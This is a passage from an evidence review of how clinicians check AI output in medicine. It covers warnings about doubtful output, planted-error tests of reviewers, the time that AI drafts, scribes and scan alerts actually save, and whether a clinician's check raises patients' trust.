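Later work has not shown that retrieved images protect against errors. Xu and colleagues tested a similar method, which showed images that resembled the patient's and had the diagnosis the AI predicted. In a separate experiment with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, these images raised accuracy by 10.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 17.0 points when it was wrong. With heat maps, accuracy rose by 9.5 points and fell by 15.3 points, respectively. Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians in any format, but this is only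 modestly reassuring because their unaided accuracy was so low.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians in that study improved most when they saw the prediction without any explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. This difference could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show that explanations harm doctors' accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations (heat maps) did not remove the effect.

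A cited source is the closest equivalent to a retrieved image for written advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time, even though the task included rating whether each source supported the AI's answer. The study compared AI help with no AI help, so it does not isolate the effect of the sources.

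Evidence of this kind is easy to display, but someone has to assemble and maintain a library of confirmed images, and the doctor has to spend time looking at them. A hospital that adopts it may see a small gain when the AI is right, but should not count on it to catch errors.

### Warnings about doubtful output

Warnings show doctors which outputs to check most closely. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with AI training did worse when a language model gave them flawed advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they then tested whether warnings would help.

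Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

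Three language models from different companies set the light's colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models are 98%, 98% and 60% confident, the average is about 85% and the light is red.

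The physicians who saw warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because a trial with planted errors is a closer test of automation bias than a comparison of average scores with a good AI. But the score combines the three cases with flawed advice and the three with correct advice, so it does not show how the warnings changed how often physicians accepted errors or rejected correct advice. The average would rise by 7.6 points if scores rose by 15.2 points on the flawed cases and stayed the same on the others, but also if they rose by 20 points on the flawed cases and fell by 4.8 on the others because physicians had started to reject good advice.

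The difference matters because correct outputs are far more common in practice than in the trial. Suppose a warning light flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half the outputs are wrong, as in the trial, about eight in nine flags are justified. But if only 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the light flags 24 wrong outputs and 97 correct ones, so only about one flag in five is justified. Doctors might learn to ignore the light or, if they followed it, override many correct outputs.

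Warnings based on confidence also fail when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If all three models were trained on the same outdated guideline, they may all make the same mistake with high confidence. The light will then be green, and the doctor may be less careful than without it. Planted errors may be easier for the models to detect than shared mistakes, because the researchers altered the recommendation after ChatGPT had produced it, so the light could work less well on errors the models make themselves.

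Lopez and colleagues found a similar limit when they used consistency as a sign of reliability. They ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models had repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal recommendations in the clinician's flawed reasoning, and this filter cut that to 5.3%. But GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of them, because it made the same mistakes across runs. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations.

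A better signal might be how often the AI has been right on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance to 272 participants, who may not have been clinicians. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. That result also raises doubts about the accuracy figure in Qazi and colleagues' warning, although their trial tested the figure and the light together, so it can't show the effect of either one alone.

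For the thyroid tool, such a signal might read "wrong on 12 of 40 similar nodules". It could reveal a weakness that isn't apparent from the tool's own confidence, but the hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for enough similar patients, and it would have the fewest for rare diseases.

### Testing a hospital's own clinicians

Results from other hospitals may not apply to a different tool and staff, so a hospital that changes its review process needs to measure the effect. Staff can take old outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, insert errors into some of them, and mix them with unaltered ones in a test queue. Clinicians then check the queue in their usual software, under their usual time limits. The test queue must have no connection to patients' records, so that nobody acts on a planted error.

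An edit counts as a detection only if it corrects the planted error. The unaltered outputs are just as important, because they show how often clinicians wrongly override the AI.

The test should resemble ordinary work. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures from the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Planting fewer errors than that experiment did would be more realistic but requires a longer queue. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recommends synthetic cases as a safe way to test how clinicians and AI interact before real use. Its cases described the scans in text, but a hospital testing radiologists should use real images.

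The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. If clinicians catch a share *p* of *n* errors, the approximate 95% interval is:

**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 0.10, so the true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. With 25 planted errors and the same detection rate, the range would be about 30% to 70%. Narrowing it to 45% to 55% would take about 400 planted errors.

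If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a queue needs 2,000 outputs to include 100 errors. Twenty clinicians could check 100 outputs each. Assuming each output takes a minute to check, this would take about 33 hours of staff time in total.

The formula assumes each planted error is caught or missed independently, but one careful doctor may catch all five in their share while another misses all five, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. The hospital should therefore spread the 100 errors over many clinicians rather than two or three. To measure separate rates for omissions, wrong doses and invented findings with the same precision, it needs about 100 errors of each kind.

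Clinicians who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient is at risk. If staff have agreed to take part, spreading the test over several weeks without announcing which sessions include it would reduce this problem.

The hospital can then compare the detection rate with the break-even point from the formula for residual error. Suppose its AI tool is wrong 3% of the time and clinicians wrongly override 19 of the 1,900 unaltered outputs, or 1%. The break-even point is then about 32%, as in the earlier example, so the check would help even if the detection rate were at the low end of its 40% to 60% interval. But the override rate is also an estimate. If it were really 1.5%, the break-even point would be about 49%, which is inside that interval, and the hospital could not be confident that the check was helping.

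Comparing two arrangements requires even more planted errors. Suppose doctors catch 50% of errors under the usual arrangement and 60% when they judge each case before seeing the AI output. A hospital would need nearly 400 planted errors in each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting that improvement. Few hospitals could manage that alone, but several that use the same tool could share a set of test cases and pool their results.

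## How much time checking takes

AI drafts are meant to save clinicians time, but catching more of the errors in them usually takes longer. Whether a clinician saves time overall depends on how long the checking takes and how much of the output is usable.

### When a draft saves time

Suppose a doctor takes *W* seconds to write a reply to a patient from scratch. With AI, the doctor first reads the draft, which takes *R* seconds. The doctor uses a share *u* of the drafts and writes a new reply to the remaining messages. A share *p* of the used drafts need correcting, which takes *E* seconds each. The average time per message is then:

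**R + upE + (1 − u)W**

Subtracting this from *W* gives the average saving per message:

**saving = u(W − pE) − R**

For example, suppose writing a message takes 180 seconds, reading a draft takes 60 and correcting it takes 100, and 60% of used drafts need correcting. Each used draft then saves an average of 180 − 0.6 × 100 = 120 seconds of writing, but the doctor spends 60 seconds reading every draft, used or not. The doctor therefore has to use more than half the drafts to save time overall. Staff at one New York health system used 19.4% of theirs. At that rate, drafts save an average of about 23 seconds of writing per message but take 60 seconds to read, so each message takes about 37 seconds longer. A doctor with 30 messages a day would lose about 18 minutes a day.

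These times are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the doctor reads every draft in full. A doctor who dismisses a bad draft after its first line loses only a few seconds. If the doctor could read only the drafts worth using, the saving in this example would be about 12 seconds per message. Real habits fall between these two cases, because a doctor has to read at least part of a draft to know whether it is usable.

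The example probably underestimates how often drafts need correcting. Nearly all AI-drafted replies in real pilots needed edits, so *p* may be close to 1. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% with minimal edits or none. If every used draft needed correcting, the doctor in the example would have to use 75% of drafts to break even.

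Clinicians also save more time when they read drafts less carefully. A doctor who approves each draft after two seconds saves a lot of time, as presumably did the physicians who sent dangerous drafts unedited in the simulated inbox exercise. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a large time saving is good unless it also knows how many errors its clinicians are catching.

### Replies to patients, timed

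The 19.4% figure comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which used the record system's logs to follow 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the AI. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a difference of about 7%.

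Staff chose when to use a draft, and may have used drafts mostly for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. Staff who wrote from scratch may also have read the draft before rejecting it, in which case the 355 seconds includes time they would not have spent without the AI. Comparing the two groups of replies cannot separate these effects.

Even at face value, saving 24 seconds on 19.4% of replies averages less than five seconds across all replies. Staff would lose all of that if they spent six seconds looking at each draft they didn't use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the message and draft together take 47. But the researchers could not be certain whether staff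 read the drafts they didn't use.

The system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no written reply. Some of these may have been thank-you notes, and staff may have dealt with others by phone. When a message needs no written reply, a draft can only add reading. If the 19.4% usage rate refers to the 20% of messages that received a reply, staff used about four of every 100 drafts. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages where they are likely to help, which would remove much of this extra reading even if the AI's writing did not improve.

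In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed reading and writing separately. They followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft together, then chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median time writing or editing | Median total |
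|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft and kept at least 10% of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Started from the draft and kept less than 10% of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

(The first two times do not add up to the total because each figure is a separate median.)

Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft took 19 seconds longer to start writing, then wrote for 14 seconds less, than those who started from a blank reply. Their total times were not significantly different. Replies took longest when clinicians started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it, which happened in a third of all replies. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies but kept a meaningful part of it in only 25%, which is not far from the New York figure.

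Replies based on drafts were also longer, with a median of 54 words against 34 for replies written from scratch. Patients may well prefer the longer replies, in which case the hospital gets a better reply for the same amount of time. The researchers excluded cases with very long reading or writing times because they thought the clinician had probably been interrupted, but this may also have excluded some difficult messages.

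The Groningen figures are averages across departments that used the drafts at very different rates. Clinicians started from the draft in 21% of replies in oncology and 95% in neurology, although all departments used the same instructions for the AI. A hospital with a similar pattern could turn drafts off for oncology and keep them for neurology.

Unlike these two studies, the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues compared clinicians who had drafts with clinicians who had none. It included 52 primary care physicians who received the tool at different times and 70 who did not receive it. According to the systematic review, physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and wrote longer replies. Waiting for the AI is unlikely to explain the extra time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*,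 the team's own paper, reports that a draft typically appeared within a minute of the patient's message.

Clinicians may feel less burdened even when drafts save them no time. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an early pilot in which draft use was 20%, reading, writing and reply times did not change, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. The paper suggests that editing may be less mentally taxing than writing. Enthusiasm for a new tool may also account for some of the improvement, since the pilot compared the same clinicians before and after, and only 73 of the 162 completed the survey.

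### Estimating the edits from text

A much larger analysis, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need, but did not time anyone. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and the clinicians' replies from a rural US hospital system. They trained models on 144,000 of these and drew their test messages from the rest. No clinician edited the AI's drafts, so the researchers based their estimates on comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written.

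A language model acting as a judge checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and parts of the draft that matched nothing in the reply counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the two counts into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing that the draft would save. Drafts from the best models scored 25% to 26%.

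When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message in different ways. A doctor might send a sound draft that differs from what they would have written, so the score probably overstates how much of it they would change.

The score is also a poor guide to how long checking takes. It gives additions and deletions equal weight, although a doctor can delete a sentence in a second or two and may need half a minute to write one. About 43% of the clinician's content was already in the best commercial model's drafts, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's. Much of the editing would therefore be deletion, which is quick, but the doctor must first read the text and decide what to remove, and the score doesn't include that work.

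Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) presents the study as a sign that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. That could be true of some drafts, but the article lists actual editing time as a subject for future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when physicians edit less than 30% of a draft. Physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. These informed impressions suggest that a draft's length matters as much as its accuracy.

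Some short corrections take a lot of thought. In one case that Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to change her diet while adjusting to the medicine. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Questions about symptoms appeared in only 2% of drafts from models without special training or prompts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

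### What AI scribes save after checking

Fewer AI scribe drafts than message drafts go unused, because clinicians have to document nearly every visit. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) provides the best evidence on time. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health care institutions, 1,809 of whom received access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025.

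The researchers measured the change in adopters' time and subtracted the change among clinicians without a scribe over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as an update to the record system. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (9.1 to 17.7). These are reductions of about 10% and 3%. Time in the system outside working hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

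These figures already account for time spent checking. A clinician who corrects a draft note in the record system is still doing documentation, so the system's logs count that time along with any typing. The study did not measure checking separately. A net saving of 16 minutes could mean that the scribe saved 20 minutes of writing and added four of checking, or that it saved 40 and added 24. In the second case, the hospital would gain far more from making checks quicker, and clinicians would be more tempted to skip them.

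Two clinics could also report the same saving for different reasons. One might have accurate drafts that clinicians read carefully, and the other poor drafts that they sign unread. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, one of the five institutions, left some notes unedited in the earlier pilot. The time data would not show whether they had read those notes and found them good enough.

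If each appointment lasts half an hour, eight hours of care contains 16 visits, so saving 16 minutes on documentation means saving one minute per visit. A new rule that added a minute of proofreading to every note would cancel that saving for the average adopter.

Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access to the scribe as an adopter, including those who rarely used it. The clinicians who used it for at least half their visits, about a third of adopters, saved more time than adopters overall, cutting documentation by 27.3 minutes. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and surgical specialists 7.0. Savings may also depend on the product, since they cite a randomised trial of two scribes in which only one reduced documentation time, by 9.5%.

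Documentation time fell by 2.6 minutes more than total time in the record system did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used some of the saved time for other work in the system, such as reviewing documentation for accuracy or answering messages. The researchers did not track how clinicians used the time, and the 2.6-minute difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who expected to benefit were probably the most likely to sign up.

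### False alarms on scans

The formula for drafts does not suit AI findings on scans, because the radiologist has to read the whole scan whatever the tool reports. The tool can save time if it helps the radiologist reach a conclusion sooner, or if the hospital lets it replace one of two readings, as some breast screening programmes do. Otherwise the radiologist spends extra time ruling out each false alarm.

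*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) measured this extra work in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' teleradiology programme, where radiologists read scans remotely for the department's hospitals. The radiologists used a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The study compared 61,704 head scans from January 2023 to February 2024 with scans from before the tool arrived.

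The tool was right on 91.7% of scans, but 4,464 of its 5,656 alerts were false, or nearly four in five. As in the thyroid example, this happened because the condition was rare. Only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed.

| Scan | Number | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before the tool | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s |
| No bleed, no alert | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed, false alert | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
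| Bleed, correct alert | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed, no alert | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

Among scans without a bleed, those with a false alert took 62 seconds longer to read than those without an alert, which added up to about 77 hours over the 14 months. Among scans with a bleed, those with an alert took 49 seconds less to read than those without one, a total of about 16 hours. If the tool caused both differences, it added nearly five times as much reading time as it saved.

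The tool may not have caused all of either difference. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) links the false alerts to image artefacts, calcium deposits, earlier surgery and areas damaged by a stroke. Scans with these features probably take longer to read even without an alert. The bleeds that the tool missed may also have been harder to see. To help find out, researchers could run the tool on the older scans and check whether the ones it flags were already slow to read.

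Averaged over all the scans without a bleed, false alerts added about five seconds, or 1%, to the reading time per scan. A hospital might gladly accept that delay if the tool found bleeds that radiologists would otherwise miss. The reading times can't show whether it did, because the study treated the radiologists' own reports as the correct answer.

Radiologists who use the tool are more critical of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice that used the same product. Seven (10.8%) agreed that it had shortened their reading time. Twelve (18.5%) agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 (33.8%) agreed that the time spent reviewing false alerts outweighed the benefits.

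These are opinions rather than timings, and radiologists annoyed by the alerts may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also reported problems that reading times don't measure. About 31% agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and some complained that false alerts led to extra consultations or that the AI's result arrived too late to be useful. However, 35% agreed that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, so some may think the extra work is worthwhile.

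Little evidence suggests that such tools save enough time elsewhere to make up for the time spent checking their output. Diagnostic Imaging describes a prospective study in which reports on scans with a brain bleed took an average of 149.9 minutes with AI and 147.1 minutes without it. These turnaround times usually include waiting in a queue, so a small change in reading time would hardly affect them.

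### Checking everything when little is wrong

Better drafts take less time to correct but not necessarily less time to check. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to make checking quicker. An AI model drafts a report on how well a patient with a long-term condition, such as diabetes or high blood pressure, is keeping to their treatment. The physician sees the whole report on one page, with charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences they support, and can edit the text there before approving it.

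Three physicians reviewed 24 cases, most of them urgent. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. One case raised a minor concern, which the physician corrected, and none raised a serious safety problem. Yet the physicians rated the time and effort saved at an average of 4.79, on a scale where 5 meant no change from writing the report by hand. Their individual averages were 5.38, 5.00 and 4.00.

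Writing such a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes. If the ratings are accurate, checking a nearly correct draft took about as long. This is plausible if most of the time goes to reviewing the readings, the medicines and the conversation with the patient, which a physician has to do whether writing a report or checking one.

Zhang and colleagues call the result an "accountability paradox". They argue that physicians cannot delegate responsibility for what they approve, so they have to check everything, however accurate the AI is. If they are right, improving the model or the screen will not save much time while the physician remains liable for the whole report.

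The study only weakly supports this explanation. The researchers did not time the reviews, so the ratings are their only evidence about time. All three physicians bore the same responsibility, so there was no comparison group with less accountability. After each case, the physicians answered 12 questions, including how accurately the report described the patient's adherence and how well it identified missing data. They would have had to read the report closely to answer, whoever was liable for it.

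A simpler explanation is that the physicians did not know where the errors were. Finding one concern in 24 cases requires checking all 24. A physician who cared about the patients but had no legal responsibility would have had the same reason to read everything.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give physicians the same reports and tell a random half of the physicians that a colleague would do the final check and sign. The software would record how long each physician spent and which charts they opened. If accountability prevents selective checking, the physicians who were not signing should skip more charts and finish sooner.

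The reason physicians read everything would affect what hospitals should change. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting physicians approve a report section by section and concentrate on the parts where the AI is less confident. They also recommend legal and insurance rules that recognise this way of working. New liability rules would save time only if physicians read everything because they fear blame. If they do so because an error could be anywhere, they first need a reliable way to tell which sections they can safely skip.

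## Whether a clinician's check raises patients' trust

Hospitals could justify some of the time clinicians spend checking AI output if the check made patients trust their results more. In the Australian survey *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 88.0% of participants agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them. But the statement was easy to agree with because it did not mention what the doctor might have to give up to make time for the review.

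Most experiments varied something other than whether a clinician checked the AI's output. Patients may value a clinician's presence or responsibility even without a check, so evidence about either does not show how much trust the check itself adds.

### A clinician in the room

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a medical professional at a clinic directs them to a booth that photographs the rash, and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits and chose the one they preferred in each.

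The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits: whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital had each approved it. Visits with and without a clinician therefore had, on average, the same mix of good and bad AI, and of approved and unapproved AI. If respondents chose the visits with a clinician more often, the clinician was almost certainly the reason.

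| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the probability of choosing the visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
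| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 points |

These are percentage points, although the paper describes respondents as "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician. Respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all the visits shown. With a gap of 18.4 points, they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without, a relative increase of about 45%.

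Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but that depends on which AIs are compared. The 32.5-point difference is between the best AI and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would want to buy. The difference between AI that matches a general practitioner and AI that outperforms a specialist is only 13.4 points, less than the effect of a clinician. These results suggest that if a hospital already has a reasonably good tool, a clinician's presence could matter more to patients than a better tool.

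The researchers used a clinician's presence to stand in for human oversight of the AI, but respondents read only "Clinician present during the visit" followed by yes or no, so they had to guess what the clinician would do. Some may have pictured a doctor examining the rash and correcting the AI, and others may have wanted someone to answer questions about treatment. A hospital might therefore keep much of this benefit if it dropped the check but kept the clinician in the room, and might get little of it if clinicians checked results in an office that patients never see.

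The 18.4 points are also an average over all the kinds of AI in the experiment, so they do not show whether people care less about having a clinician involved when the AI outperforms specialists. A hospital would need to know that before relaxing the check on a very accurate tool.

### Someone to answer for the diagnosis

In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 130 members of UK prostate cancer support groups about AI that helps diagnose prostate biopsies. Pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, normally make this diagnosis. Most respondents (122, or 94%) said they would be comfortable with AI assistance but would want to know that a pathologist was responsible for interpreting the AI output and for the final report.

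That statement combines comfort with AI and a wish for someone to take responsibility, so it can't show how many patients would object if nobody took responsibility. Two other questions measure the effect of a check more directly. When asked about an AI diagnosis that their biopsy was benign, 120 of 129 patients (93%) said they would be comfortable but would want a pathologist to double-check it. Only 30 of 130 (23%) said they would be comfortable if the pathologist was confident in the AI but did not check the result.

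The gap of 70 percentage points is much larger than the effect of a clinician's presence on choices between visits. The questions probably exaggerate the gap, because respondents saw both arrangements and the first question mentioned wanting a double check. Still, a check might matter most to these patients when the result is benign, since a missed cancer could go untreated.

The sample was also unusual. The survey went to at least 1,092 people, and no more than about 12% replied. All the respondents were men in prostate cancer groups, and 86% were over 65. Their views are valuable because they knew what a biopsy result could mean, but people who join support groups and answer surveys about AI may not be typical patients.

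In interviews and focus groups reported in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), Belgian patients with the same disease gave a similar account, consistently assigning responsibility to physicians. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Yet of the 51 patients who completed the study's questionnaire, 45.1% were willing to have AI used in their own diagnosis and another 45.1% were unsure. The scenario described the AI as a tool to support decisions, so keeping a physician in charge did not remove patients' doubts.

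*Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups in which 34 people in western Germany imagined that their doctor suspected multiple sclerosis and was sending them for a scan. All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, as long as the radiologist interpreted the findings and made the final diagnosis together with the referring doctor.

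Many participants wanted the radiologist to look at the images and reach an independent opinion, rather than only check that the AI's answer was plausible. They wanted that opinion to take into account the patient's history and anything the AI was not designed to find. One participant said it would be very important to be with the doctor and watch him take another close look.

They also doubted that radiologists would keep this up. One participant expected that results would "simply be checked off more quickly", with each doctor relying on the previous doctor's approval. These patients understood a check to mean a second diagnosis. Most of them were well educated and comfortable with technology, and a focus group cannot show how common their views are.

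### Who judges first

Trust also seems to depend on whether the doctor or the AI judges first. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis.

| Arrangement | Share who trusted it most |
|---|---|
| The doctor diagnoses from their own expertise alone | 62.8% |
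| The doctor diagnoses first, then uses AI to confirm | 26.7% |
| The AI diagnoses first, then the doctor reviews and confirms | 7.8% |
| No preference or don't know | 2.7% |

Most verification requirements have the doctor check a note, reply or report that the AI has already drafted, which is the least popular of the three arrangements. A doctor using a tool that marks scans can more easily judge first, but only by looking at the scan before seeing the marks.

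The 7.8% may understate how many people would trust a diagnosis made this way, because respondents could pick only one arrangement. Someone who slightly preferred a doctor alone counts the same as someone who would refuse AI altogether. The question also had no option for AI without a doctor, so it can't show whether a doctor's review makes people trust an AI diagnosis more. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, and nearly two-thirds were men.

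*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested order more carefully in two vignette experiments, in which people react to written cases that differ only in the feature under study. Participants in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency visit for a detached retina, an assessment of future health risks based on an image of the eye, and a follow-up for glaucoma. After each visit, they rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

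In the first experiment, each of the 489 participants read about one of three kinds of visit, so they could not compare them. In one, the doctor used no AI. In another, a "descriptive" AI highlighted features in the images and left the diagnosis to the doctor. In the third, a "diagnostic" AI also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

The second experiment repeated this with 570 participants and also varied when the doctor looked at the AI output. For some participants, the doctor looked at it together with the images, and for others, the doctor looked at it after studying the images and stating an opinion.

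| How the doctor used AI | Average trust, first experiment | Average trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Descriptive AI, together with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| Diagnostic AI, together with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Descriptive AI, after the doctor's own opinion | Not tested | 5.54 |
| Diagnostic AI, after the doctor's own opinion | Not tested | 5.35 |

The main result was the same in both experiments. When the doctor saw everything at once, participants trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had only highlighted features, by 0.37 points in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. In both, trust was also lower than when the doctor used no AI.

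This loss of trust largely disappeared when the doctor gave an opinion first. Trust in decisions made with diagnostic AI was 0.48 points higher than when the doctor saw everything at once, and it no longer differed significantly from trust in decisions made with descriptive AI or without AI. The gap in trust between the two types of AI shrank by an estimated 0.46 points, but the size of this effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.8).

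Trust was significantly higher for a doctor using descriptive AI than for a doctor without AI in the second experiment (by 0.34 points), but not in the first. People who read about highlighted images may sometimes think the examination was more thorough, but one positive result out of two is not enough to rely on.

A doctor made the final decision in every version of these visits and always reviewed the suggestion when diagnostic AI was used. Even with that review, trust was still lower than when a doctor worked alone. Like Karger's focus groups, participants responded to whether the doctor seemed to have reached an independent opinion. Several wrote that the AI's suggestion might influence the doctor.

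Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less. In the first experiment, it did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, it was lowest (5.38) when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images, but this was not significantly below the 5.54 for a doctor without AI. Patients may accept treatment for a serious eye problem even if they doubt how the doctor found it. All the visits ended with a worrying result that called for action, and people might have been less willing to accept a reassuring one.

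Most participants in both experiments were working students, and their average age was about 25, which is young for glaucoma. Some missed the differences the researchers were testing. In the second experiment, 81 failed a question about what the AI had done, and another 108 failed one about when the doctor had looked at it. The main pattern held when Schaffernak and colleagues included these people, but real patients could easily miss the same details in a hurried explanation.

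### What a label changes

Patients often cannot watch the doctor work, and may learn about the AI only from a line of text. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested how such a line affects people's opinion of medical advice. Participants read four short exchanges between a patient and an online health service, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same advice, but the label credited it to a doctor, to AI or to both.

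In the first study, with 1,050 participants, people rated the advice as more reliable when the label named only a doctor than when it credited both a doctor and AI. The difference was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the doctor-only label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The gap in empathy ratings was similar.

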